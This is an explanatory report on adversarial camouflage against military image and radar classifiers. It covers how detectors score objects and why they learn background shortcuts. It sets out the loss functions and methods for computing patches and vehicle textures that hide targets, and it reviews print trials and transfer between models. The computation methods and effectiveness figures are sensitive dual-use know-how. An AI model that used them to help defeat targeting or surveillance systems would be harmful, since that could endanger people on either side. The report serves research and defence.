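# Adversarial camouflage, signal spoofing and civilian imitation against military AI classifiers

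## How a military classifier decides what it is looking at

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find and label vehicles, ships, aircraft and people in photographs, radar images and radio signals. A classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "truck" or "ambulance", to its input. A detector also locates the objects, which is necessary when a drone films a long stretch of road with one truck on it. Both make mistakes, and an opponent can cause mistakes deliberately by using paint, decoys, false radio signals or patterns computed from a model's responses, or by making military units look and move like civilian ones.

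Much of this deception is ordinary warfare. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, lists smokescreens against laser-guided munitions, thermal camouflage and radar jamming among the forerunners, but considers the weakness under attack new. A smokescreen blocks a laser's line of sight, whereas a deception aimed at a model exploits behaviour that comes from its training data and can go badly wrong on inputs that no person would find confusing. His example is a turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed in 2017. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90% certainty, and still did so when the researchers turned it over.

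### From pixels to a box on a screen

A camera frame reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a high-definition frame holds about six million. The early layers of the network respond to small local patterns, such as an edge or a change from dark to light. Later layers combine these into larger features, something like a wheel or the long straight side of a cargo bed. The network learns these features during training, without an engineer specifying them. The developer runs labelled images through the network, measures how far its outputs fall from the correct labels, and adjusts its weights (the millions of internal numbers that determine how it combines features) to shrink the gap.

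A trained network classifies camera images using numerical weights learned from example images, which it does not store. People can't easily tell from the weights which features will count towards "truck". The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes a drone's software as comparing camera images with examples uploaded beforehand, which is a fair description of what the process achieves but a loose one of how it works.

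The detector uses the features to propose candidate boxes, often thousands per frame. In many common designs, each box has an objectness score, which estimates from 0 to 1 how likely the box is to contain any object, and a class score for each label the model can assign. The software multiplies the objectness score by each class score to get a confidence for that label. If a box around the truck has an objectness score of 0.9 and a "truck" score of 0.8, its confidence for "truck" is 0.72. The software then discards every box below a confidence threshold, such as 0.5, and removes near-duplicates from the rest so that the operator sees one box around the truck. Some newer detectors use class scores without a separate objectness score, but their users still have to set a threshold.

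One way to beat a detector is to lower its objectness score. If something on the truck reduces that score from 0.9 to 0.6, the combined score falls to 0.48 and the box disappears, even though "truck" still scores higher than every other label. The truck does not have to blend into the road or resemble anything else. People choose the threshold, and lowering it to 0.3 would recover this truck, probably along with some sheds and shadows. Moving the threshold mostly trades missed trucks (false negatives) against sheds labelled as trucks (false positives).

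The detector outputs each remaining candidate as a box marking its position, a label and a score. A score of 0.72 can be read as a 72% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked the model's scores against its actual record in similar conditions. The box may then appear on an operator's screen as a cue, or go straight to the software that steers a weapon.

### Whatever separates the classes

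A classifier learns to use any feature that helps distinguish one label from another in training, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that an algorithm learns on its own to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. Forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues for a model built to detect Russian vehicles in Ukraine, so vivid stripes on a truck might cause the model to misidentify it.

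Radar classifiers can identify a vehicle from the ground around it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images of the ground from radar echoes, even at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, SAR researchers have tested their classifiers on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and networks now label about 99% of the test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a modern network on the same images with a large central square blanked out, which removed the vehicle and left only a 16-pixel frame of bare ground. The network still named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that the people who collected MSTAR often imaged all the examples of one vehicle type against the same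 background, which is the likely reason a network can score well by recognising the background.

A classifier that relies on the background can fail when the vehicle moves to a new setting. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle models, and trained a network on images from two plain settings, sandstone and bare soil. It correctly labelled 96.8% of held-out images from those settings, but only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland settings. Training and testing on the vehicle alone, with the surroundings blanked, raised accuracy in the new settings to 30.8%. The background had been misleading the network, but most of the loss remained without it, so something about the vehicles' own radar signatures must also fail to carry over. Pretraining on more radar data did not help. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, relied on the background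 four to six percentage points more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Accuracy also drops when the radar views a vehicle from an angle unlike those in the training data. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees. When no vehicle type had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had such images and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to the types that had them. A classifier of this sort has to choose a type from its list, so it is apt to mistake an unfamiliar view of one vehicle for a familiar view of another.

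These are one researcher's results on public benchmarks. Armies do not publish their training sets, so the size of the effect in fielded systems is unknown. However, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) also describes the same dependence on background, along with a bias towards local texture over shape or contour. The texture bias suggests that repainting a vehicle, which changes its texture but not its shape, might mislead a classifier, at least one that uses camera images.

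### Too few pictures of tanks

More varied training images would weaken these shortcuts, but military developers have trouble getting them. Kwik points out that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce, unlike labelled pictures of dogs. He cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which expects the scarcity of good, representative data to be a significant problem for AI in armed conflict. The data is scarce partly because owners restrict access to operational imagery, and because photographing each vehicle from every distance and angle, in every landscape and configuration, costs more than most projects can afford.

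Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had only 959 photographs scraped from the web to cover 15 vehicle types, including the Leopard tank and the BTR-80 troop carrier (*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, 2026). After they set some aside for validation and testing, 24 per type remained for training. They trained a current detector on either 24 or 8 photographs per type, then tuned an image generator on the same photographs to produce 150 artificial ones per type. With 8 real photographs per type, the artificial images raised the detector's mean average precision, a measure that combines how many objects it finds with how many of its boxes are right, by up to 8 points.

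Synthetic images are useful, but detectors trained only on them often do worse on real infrared images, according to *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026). A generator trained on eight photographs of a vehicle is also unlikely to produce disguises that an opponent has yet to invent.

A military model can also generalise too far. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses. A model that recognises only close matches to its training images is less likely to mistake a school bus for a military one, but it is also easier to evade by repainting a vehicle. More data can ease this trade-off but probably not remove it, because the opponent chooses what the next vehicle looks like.

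### What an attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want to hide an object, change its label, or create a false one. Hiding an object means pushing the score of every box around it below the threshold. Changing the label leaves the box in place but alters the class scores, so that the system labels a tank as a lorry. Kwik's worst case is the reverse, a pattern that makes a system label handbags as rifles near a busy market. Creating a false object means getting the system to give a high score to something worthless, such as an inflatable tank.

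Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues note in the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that large numbers of decoys can do damage because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. In their scenario, people review the positive detections before anyone acts. This gives hiding an advantage over decoys, though the study does not dwell on it, because the reviewers who might catch a decoy do not check the stretches of road where the software found nothing.

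An attacker's chance of fooling a classifier depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and its weights and can calculate which changes to an input will push the output furthest from the truth. In a black-box attack with queries, the attacker lacks the weights but can submit images, observe the scores and improve a pattern by trial and error. An attacker with no access at all must train a substitute model, compute a pattern against it, and hope the pattern also fools the target model, which is called transfer.

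Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a classifier helps an attacker, but they did not test attacks that query the classifier. Their target was a simple network that sorted small everyday photographs into ten categories with 73% accuracy, and they altered the images digitally.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The network and its weights | 8% |
| Its design and its training data | 10% |
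| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing among ten categories would give about 10% accuracy, so although total secrecy raised the model's accuracy by ten points, it left the model close to useless. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training images to imitate an attacker with a different sensor, accuracy rose only to 20%. The researchers caution that results will vary from one model to another, and altering a digital image is far easier than altering a truck. Still, the experiment suggests that secrecy would work poorly as the main defence.

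All these deceptions act on a model in use and need no access to the developer's computers. In data poisoning, by contrast, someone tampers with the images or labels before or during training.

### Who authorises the strike

The consequences of a wrong label depend on how the label is used. In a decision aid, a person considers the model's output and then decides. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, American troops used Maven, the Pentagon's main AI platform for sifting battlefield data and prioritising targets. An officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that one decision took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A human approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. That person could have rejected a false positive if the three minutes left enough time to examine it.

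In terminal guidance, an operator chooses the target and software then holds the lock through the last seconds of flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides in the Ukraine war now use this routinely. In Ukrainian tests in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use the technology. At this stage, a disguise can still break the lock or draw it onto something else, but it is too late to stop the operator from picking out the vehicle.

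In autonomous engagement, no person approves the particular target. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, and the US military's wording is almost identical. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation, software on one of them selected what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, and three civilians died.

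The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have a side in the war, but it is physical. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for reaching an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, says the reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but the newspaper did not show the one that killed. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls the case "partial autonomy" because people picked the general area, but this does not affect whether the drone counts as autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The case may not have been the first, since Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report of a Ukrainian test on Russian soldiers around mid-2024.

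The wreckage can also help an army deceive the classifier, because a drone without a radio link has to carry its model on board. The computer at Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so investigators could read what kinds of target the developers had trained it to attack. An army that recovers such a computer with the weights intact goes from knowing nothing about the model to having nearly white-box access.

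An opponent can choose among several deceptions, which differ in what they alter and which sensor they address.

| Deception | What it changes | Sensor | Error it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed patch or full-coverage texture | Surface pattern, calculated against a model | Cameras | Object missed or mislabelled |
| Striped paint and improvised coverings | Surface appearance, moved away from the training images | Cameras | Object missed or mislabelled |
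| Decoys and painted outlines | The scene, by adding a false object | Cameras; also thermal and radar if the decoy imitates heat or echoes | False positive |
| Thermal and radar disguise | Heat pattern or radar echo | Thermal cameras, radar | Object missed or mislabelled |
| Signal spoofing | Radio signals that carry position or identity | Navigation and identification receivers | False position, false identity or a vessel that does not exist |
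| Civilian imitation | Appearance, emissions or movement | Any, including the human eye | Military object labelled civilian |

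## Patterns computed to defeat a detector

An attacker computes a deceptive pattern with the same method developers use to train a network. During training, software adjusts the network's weights until it gives the right outputs for a fixed set of images. The attacker leaves the trained detector's weights unchanged and has the software adjust the colours of a pattern in the image until the outputs are wrong.

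### Lowering the score step by step

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people from YOLOv2, a widely used detector, behind a square of printed cardboard about 40 centimetres across. Their software started with a square of random colours and pasted it onto the middle of each person in photographs of pedestrians. It ran the photographs through the detector, took the highest objectness score, and worked backwards through the network to find which small colour change to each pixel in the square would lower that score. It made all those changes at once and repeated the cycle with more photographs. The same square had to work on every photograph, so the pattern could not depend on one person's coat.

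Working backwards requires the weights, so this is a white-box attack.

The software searches for the pattern that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one person, and a single box above the threshold is enough for a detection, so lowering the average score would not help much.

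The non-printability score, $L_{nps}$, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

The software measures the distance from each pixel $p$ in the patch $P$ to the closest colour $c$ in a set $C$ of printable colours, then adds up these distances. Without this term, the software might choose a luminous green that ink cannot reproduce, and the printed patch would differ from the pattern that fooled the detector.

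Total variation, $L_{tv}$, penalises abrupt changes of colour by comparing each pixel with its neighbours in the next row and column:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{\Delta_{\downarrow}(p)^2 + \Delta_{\rightarrow}(p)^2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\downarrow}(p)$ is the difference in colour between pixel $p$ and the one below it, and $\Delta_{\rightarrow}(p)$ is the difference between $p$ and the one to its right. The sum is large for speckle and small for broad areas of colour. Speckle is a poor choice because a distant camera blurs it into its average colour, and the blurring increases with altitude.

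The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the penalties, and researchers choose them by trial and error. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used the same three terms against detectors of cars seen from above, and chose their smoothness weight partly because the resulting patches looked less unnatural.

The printability term is crude because researchers usually take $C$ from a generic list of colours rather than from the printer that will make the patch, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their own printer could reproduce. In simulated aerial images, limiting a patch to those colours made it more effective against three of six models that label every pixel,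 but less effective against two of four detectors.

Thys and colleagues tested how well square patches hid people from the detector YOLOv2. Of the people it detected without a patch, it still found 87% when each was covered with a square of random colours, and 26% when the square was computed to lower the objectness score. Squares computed to lower only the "person" score left 78% detected, and those computed to lower the product of the two scores left 39%. One of the product squares came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. A patch like that depends on the model having a "teddy bear" label, which a military model presumably lacks. Lowering objectness avoids this problem because it does not push the detector towards any other label.

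### Averaging over angle, distance and light

During the loop, Thys and colleagues rotated the pasted squares by up to 20 degrees and varied their size, brightness and contrast, so that the result would survive a real camera. The general technique is expectation over transformation, which comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Patterns computed for a single picture often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. The remedy is to put those changes into the computation and look for the pattern that does best on average:

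$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here $x$ is an object's original surface pattern and $x'$ the altered one. Each $t$ is one set of conditions, such as angle, distance and light level, drawn from a chosen range $T$, and $t(x')$ is the picture a camera would take in those conditions. The first average rewards a high probability for $y$, the wrong label that the attacker wants. The second penalises visible colour differences from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Since the software can't average over every possible view, it averages over a fresh batch drawn at each step.

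For a solid object, $t$ includes rendering a 3D model. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours, plus a constant. The software can therefore trace a change in the classifier's output back to particular spots on, say, a turtle's shell.

The main demonstration by Athalye and colleagues was the 3D-printed turtle described earlier, for which they had picked "rifle" at random as the wrong label. They photographed the turtle 100 times from many viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. The classifier recognised an unaltered print every time. A baseball with a pattern computed for the label "espresso" was less effective. The classifier labelled it espresso in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10.

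A pattern that must work in a wider range of conditions generally has to be more visible. A pattern that works from most directions and fails from a few still scores well on average, but a drone that circles the vehicle will sooner or later see it from one of those few.

### Patches on aircraft and beside cars

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues applied the loop to parked aircraft, which are hard to cover with a camouflage net. The team came mainly from TNO, the Dutch research organisation, and included staff of the Dutch defence ministry. They pasted patches onto aircraft in satellite and other aerial images, and computed the patches to defeat a version of YOLOv2 trained on such images. Because an aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, they rotated the patches through 360 degrees, and the resulting designs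 were roughly circular.

Average precision (AP) measures the detector's performance on a scale from 0 to 100, with the unaltered images scoring 100 by definition. A patch with a fifth of the width and height of the box around an aircraft lowered AP to 5.6, but random noise of the same size lowered it to 52.3. A patch with a tenth of the box's width and height, covering about 1% of its area, lowered AP to 37.8, while noise of that size left it at 94.0. The smaller patch is the more impressive result because almost all of its effect came from the computed pattern rather than from covering part of the aircraft.

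Without such a control, researchers can mistake the effect of any sticker for the effect of the computed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues compared each of their roof decals with a control of the same size. After they subtracted the control's effect, the pattern itself caused no detector to miss more than about 2.6% of vehicles.

Adhikari and colleagues also tried a patch on the ground next to the aircraft. It lowered AP to 83.3, compared with 99.0 for noise. A patch on top of the aircraft lowered AP much more. They did not print any of their patches. They mention earlier work in which Aurdal and colleagues computed patches that made a classifier label a military ship as civilian.

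Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips were more effective in digital tests, lowering the objectness score by up to 85.5% on average, but the roof patch worked better once they were printed. Strips on the ground can affect the score because a detector uses an object's surroundings as well as the object, much as the radar classifiers described earlier identified vehicles from bare ground. The strips are only useful for a parked car.

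### Textures for whole vehicles

A patch on a vehicle's roof works only when the camera can see the roof, so researchers turned to textures that cover the whole vehicle. They wrap these textures around a 3D model and render it from many sides. In CAMOU (2018), one of the earliest examples, the attackers could not work backwards through the rendering software, so they trained a second network to imitate it. Later attackers used renderers designed to let them work backwards from the detector's score to the texture. *ALLUDE* (2026), an open-source system for testing these textures, lists two of these later attacks, FCA and RAUCA, as computed against YOLOv3 with full access to its weights.

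In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) also attacked YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, but tried to make the simulation more realistic. They used 3D Gaussian splatting to rebuild a car from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. This technique normally stores how each blob looks from each direction, with the lighting mixed in. An optimiser can then give the same surface one pattern when seen from the left and another from the right, which paint cannot do. Lou and colleagues separated the surface colour from the light falling on it, and let the optimiser change only the colour. A second model adjusted the background to match each new lighting.

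They also dealt with the weakness of plain averaging. Their software keeps a running score $s_i$ for each combination of angle, distance and light, which rises when the detector keeps finding the car in those conditions. It then chooses the conditions for the next step with probability

$$P(c_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

so that it practises most on the views where the texture fails. A small $\tau$ concentrates the practice on the very worst views. Mathematically, this comes close to minimising the detector's best result over all conditions, instead of its average result.

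The test used 4,320 simulated images of the car, in six kinds of weather and lighting, at four distances, and from every side and height. YOLOv3's AP fell from 52.5 for the plain car to 2.3 for the textured one. The plain car's score was already low, probably because the test included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead. Training on the hard views helped moderately, lowering the average AP across six detectors from 9.7 to 6.8. Separating colour from light helped more, as the average was 12.6 without it.

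On a 1:24 model car covered in printed stickers, the texture reduced YOLOv3's AP from 91.3 to 28.4. The paper reports a 6.1-point lead over the best earlier texture in this trial, but its results list an earlier texture, ACTIVE, with an AP of 32.8, so the lead is 4.4 points.

Covering a real vehicle in a detailed texture takes an expensive vinyl printer and trained installers. *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, measured how well patterns work when they have to be easier to make. The researchers restricted the patterns to coarse blocks about 15 centimetres across, kept them off the windows, or limited them to five colours taken from typical backgrounds. They computed the patterns with one renderer and checked them with a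 second, more realistic one. The figures below are the net share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors missed once the patterns were applied.

| Pattern on the vehicle | Renderer used to compute it | More realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96% | 70% |
| Coarse blocks | 95% | 64% |
| Windows left clear | 76% | 44% |
| Coarse blocks, five background colours, windows left clear | 13% | 45% |
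| Random coarse blocks in fixed colours (control) | 3% | 20% |

Using coarse blocks, which can be painted with stencils, weakened the pattern only slightly. Keeping the windows clear weakened it much more. Oddly, the most practical pattern, in the fourth row, did over three times better in the renderer it was not computed for. A difference of that size between two simulations is a reason to be careful with any single simulated figure. The detectors were also fairly weak, with AP of 50 to 63 on real photographs, compared with more than 80 for the same designs trained on real images. Bending the vehicle's bodywork also worked in simulation, but only with deformations so large that the researchers judged it impractical.

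### Staying inconspicuous to people

None of the three terms in the standard objective accounts for how a patch looks to people. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) notes that patches computed in the usual way remain conspicuous despite the printability and smoothness penalties. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues likewise found that an optimiser free to choose any colours tends towards saturated ones. A garish aircraft may be no problem for its owner if people look only at the images that software has flagged, but it is a serious one if a drone pilot is watching the video.

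Every new penalty added to the objective rules out some patterns that would have fooled the detector. Adhikari and colleagues added a penalty for colourfulness, and the resulting patch was much less effective than the colourful patch of the same size. They concluded that colour plays an important part in fooling the detector.

In later experiments that complicate this conclusion, Shrestha and colleagues computed eleven further patches with different sets of colours. Neither the number of colours nor their saturation explained how well a patch worked. The choice of hues mattered more. Among palettes alike in number of colours, lightness and saturation, net success ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. A dull pattern can therefore still work, but which hues are inconspicuous depends on the landscape, and those hues may not affect the model.

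Some recent designs start from camouflage colours. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds clothing patterns from small tiles in a fixed set of colours, and software learns the tiles and their arrangement. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) designs clothing to hide people from drones. Its objective penalises departures from common military colours, such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey, and from the local contrast of ordinary camouflage. Instead of lowering the objectness score, the method lowers the overlap between the person and any confident "person" box, so that the detector will either draw no box there or give the box another label.

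The clothing hid its wearer in 93% of simulated images when its pattern was computed against Faster R-CNN, an older but still common detector. The figure was 59% without training at several apparent sizes, and 2.7% for the square from Thys and colleagues, repeated across the clothing. These results are strong, but the simulated camera looked down at angles of only 2 to 18 degrees, more like the view from a low hill than from a drone overhead. The main comparison also has no row for ordinary clothes, which matters more for some detectors than others. With SSD, another of the eight detectors in the test, even the weakest pattern hid the wearer in about a quarter of images, which suggests that SSD misses many people whatever they wear.

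Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator in two stages to repaint vehicles in photographs. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and two of its researchers are co-authors. In the first stage, the generator learns, without a detector, to copy the look of a reference area onto the vehicle while preserving its shape and shading. The second stage adds a penalty whenever a detector classifies the vehicle as anything but background, and another that keeps the colours close to those of the first stage.

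The reference area can be the vehicle's immediate surroundings, but a moving vehicle would then need constant repainting. The researchers therefore also tried using a feature common to the whole scene, such as trees for cars in a car park or water for boats on a lake.

They tested both versions on aerial photographs of a district in New Zealand and on everyday photographs taken mostly from the ground. With Faster R-CNN as the target, AP on the aerial photographs fell from 98.3 to 18.3 when the car's appearance was based on its surroundings, and to 27.5 when it was based on the scene. On the everyday photographs, AP fell from 85.6 to 15.0 and 16.6, respectively. Part of the drop must come from ordinary camouflage, since a car painted like the grass around it is harder to find.

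The AP figures are for edited photographs. The generator repaints each photograph separately, for one viewpoint, but a fleet of real cars would need one paint scheme that worked from every side. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. As a partial check, they projected the edited patterns onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them, and the detector's confidence still dropped.

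Neither project shows that people would overlook the disguise. Yan and colleagues measured how closely the clothing's colours matched its surroundings, and the colour and contrast penalties raised the match from 64% to 75%, but no observers took part. Fang and colleagues asked people which of three methods best matched the reference area. Participants chose the new method 53% of the time when the reference was the surroundings and 85% when it came from the scene. This tested only style, and a car that matches a picture of trees very well can still stand out in an open car park. A direct test would time how long observers take to find the vehicle with and without the pattern.

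### Why a pattern may fail on another model

The loop adjusts a pattern to one network's weights. A second network, trained on other images or built differently, combines its features differently, so a colour change that lowers the first network's score may not affect the second's. Some patterns still transfer, because networks that learn the same task rely on some of the same cues. In the RAND experiment described earlier, attacks computed on a substitute network were nearly as damaging as those computed with the target's own weights, but the researchers altered the images digitally.

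Results for patterns on objects vary far more. Thys and colleagues found that their square patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, whereas Adhikari and colleagues cite a 2020 project by Wu and colleagues in which patches computed against YOLO fooled Faster R-CNN. The table shows how each of the three 2026 designs, from Lou, Yan and Fang and their colleagues, performed against the model it was designed to fool and against the unfamiliar model it fooled least.

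| Pattern | Computed against | Result on that model | Weakest result on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle texture | YOLOv3 | AP 52.5 to 2.3 | DINO: AP 89.9 to 74.2 |
| Clothing | Faster R-CNN | 93% of wearers missed | YOLOv3: 40% missed |
| Clothing | YOLOv8 | 67% of wearers missed | YOLOv9: 14% missed |
| Repainted vehicles, everyday photographs | Faster R-CNN | AP 85.6 to 15.8 | ViTDet: AP 91.4 to 40.0 |

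Lou and colleagues also tried their texture on two large general-purpose models, DINO and GLIP. Like DINO, GLIP held up fairly well, with AP falling from 93.9 to 67.5. On four of the five smaller detectors they had not computed the texture for, AP fell below 6. A texture that almost completely defeats an older detector may only partly weaken a stronger one, which is a problem for an attacker who expects the opponent to upgrade.

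Fang and colleagues' repainted vehicles transferred best, even to multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. These models correctly answered whether an aerial photograph contained a vehicle 96% of the time for the originals and about 11% for the repainted versions. A likely explanation is that repainting a whole vehicle to resemble trees or grass removes cues that every model needs, while a small patch exploits a weakness specific to one model. Shrestha and colleagues' analysis of their roof decals suggests that even patches work partly by removing cues. The decals weakened the evidence for a vehicle in the area they covered and did not draw the model's attention to themselves.

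The clothing pattern computed against Faster R-CNN hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 66% of images, almost the same as the pattern computed against YOLOv8 itself. Against YOLOv9, the Faster R-CNN pattern succeeded in 56% of images, compared with 14% for the YOLOv8 pattern. Similarity in name between the substitute and the target evidently did not determine how well the pattern worked, but an attacker who has to guess still has no reliable rule for choosing a substitute in advance.

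Attackers who don't know which detector they face can compute one pattern against several at once. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did this with three detectors of different designs, weighting their errors so that none dominated the total. The attacker must still guess which models resemble the opponent's, unless a recovered drone contains the real one. Even then, the advantage may be temporary, because the developer can retrain the model, including on the attacker's patterns.

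## How computed patterns perform once printed

A computed pattern degrades when it is printed and photographed. The printer shifts its colours, sunlight causes glare, and a distant camera reduces it to a few dozen pixels. Software can simulate these losses while computing the pattern, but only testing a real print in front of a camera can show whether the simulation was good enough. Shrestha and colleagues point out that most published evidence is still digital. Trials with full-size vehicles seen from above have had conflicting results. One team found that a printed patch could cut a detector's score for a car by more than half, while another found no video frame in which its patches worked as intended.

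### A patch on the roof and strips on the ground

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful trial, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They retrained YOLOv3 to find cars in overhead images and computed patterns against it with full access to its weights. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Their roof patch was a sheet of coated paper 119 by 84 centimetres. They also tried three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide.

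They measured the effect with an objectness score ratio:

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{with}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{without}}}$$

The ratio is the car's average objectness score over all the frames filmed with the pattern, divided by its average over all the frames filmed without it. A ratio of 1 means the pattern had no effect, and lower ratios mean a stronger effect. If a car scores 0.90 without a pattern, a ratio of 0.343 means it scores 0.90 × 0.343 = 0.31 with one, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 discards it. With a ratio of 0.746, the car scores 0.67 and the detector still reports it.

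| Scene and car | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Roof patch, moving | Ground strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| Side street, white | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Car park, grey | 0.509 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, white | 0.746 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue | not tested | 0.208 | not tested | not tested |

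The roof patch was clearly effective in the side street, in sun and shade and on moving cars. In the car park, the grey and white cars in sunlight kept at least twice as much of their score as in the side street. This may be because of the extra 20 metres of height, or because the researchers computed a separate patch for each scene. The blue car's low ratio is hard to interpret because the detector was less confident about that car even without a patch.

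Because the ratio compares averages, it doesn't give the share of frames in which the detector lost the car. An average of 0.31 could come from a steady low score or from one that repeatedly rises above the threshold. The 4,699 side-street frames with patterns amount to about three minutes of video, and neighbouring frames of a parked car are almost identical, so they provide less evidence than 4,699 independent images would.

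The outdoor results in Woo and Lee come from Du and colleagues' trial, so the two papers count as one outdoor trial. All eleven ratios match those of Du and colleagues, whom Woo and Lee credit in their table, and the frame totals are sums of Du's totals. The range Woo and Lee highlight for the roof patch, 0.197 to 0.343, covers only the side street. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du's trial as evidence that patches survive printing, and Woo and Lee's paper as independent evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results, although the outdoor measurements are the same.

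In Woo and Lee's own digital tests, the strips achieved the average reduction of 85.5% mentioned earlier, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch did better on both cars that Du and colleagues had also filmed with strips. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car. Software places them perfectly every time, but people lay them slightly out of line and the camera's angle changes, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The explanation is plausible, but two parked cars in sunlight are weak evidence for it.

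Both teams also tried adding artificial rain, snow and fog while computing the patterns, and concluded that this did not help. Woo and Lee's figures are mixed. Patterns computed with weather reduced the objectness score less than those computed without it, but they reduced the detector's average precision slightly more in all six comparisons. For the roof patch on ordinary images, average precision fell from 56.2 to 4.1 with weather in the computation and to 6.0 without it.

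### What a plain sheet of paper would have done

Any large sheet on a car's roof covers part of the car, so these trials, like those of the aircraft patches described earlier, need a control sheet of the same size with an ordinary pattern.

Du and colleagues tested random patterns as a control only digitally. In images of the side street, random patterns on the roof lowered the score by 29% on average, compared with 71% for computed ones. In images of the car park, the figures were 51% and 88%. Outdoors, the computed patch lowered the scores of the grey and white cars in the car park by 49% and 25%, no more than random patterns did digitally in the same scene. This comparison is rough because the scores were averaged differently in the two tests, but without a printed control there is little reason to credit those two results to the computation. The side-street results are much stronger evidence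 that the computation had an effect, since the roof patch lowered scores there by 66% to 80%.

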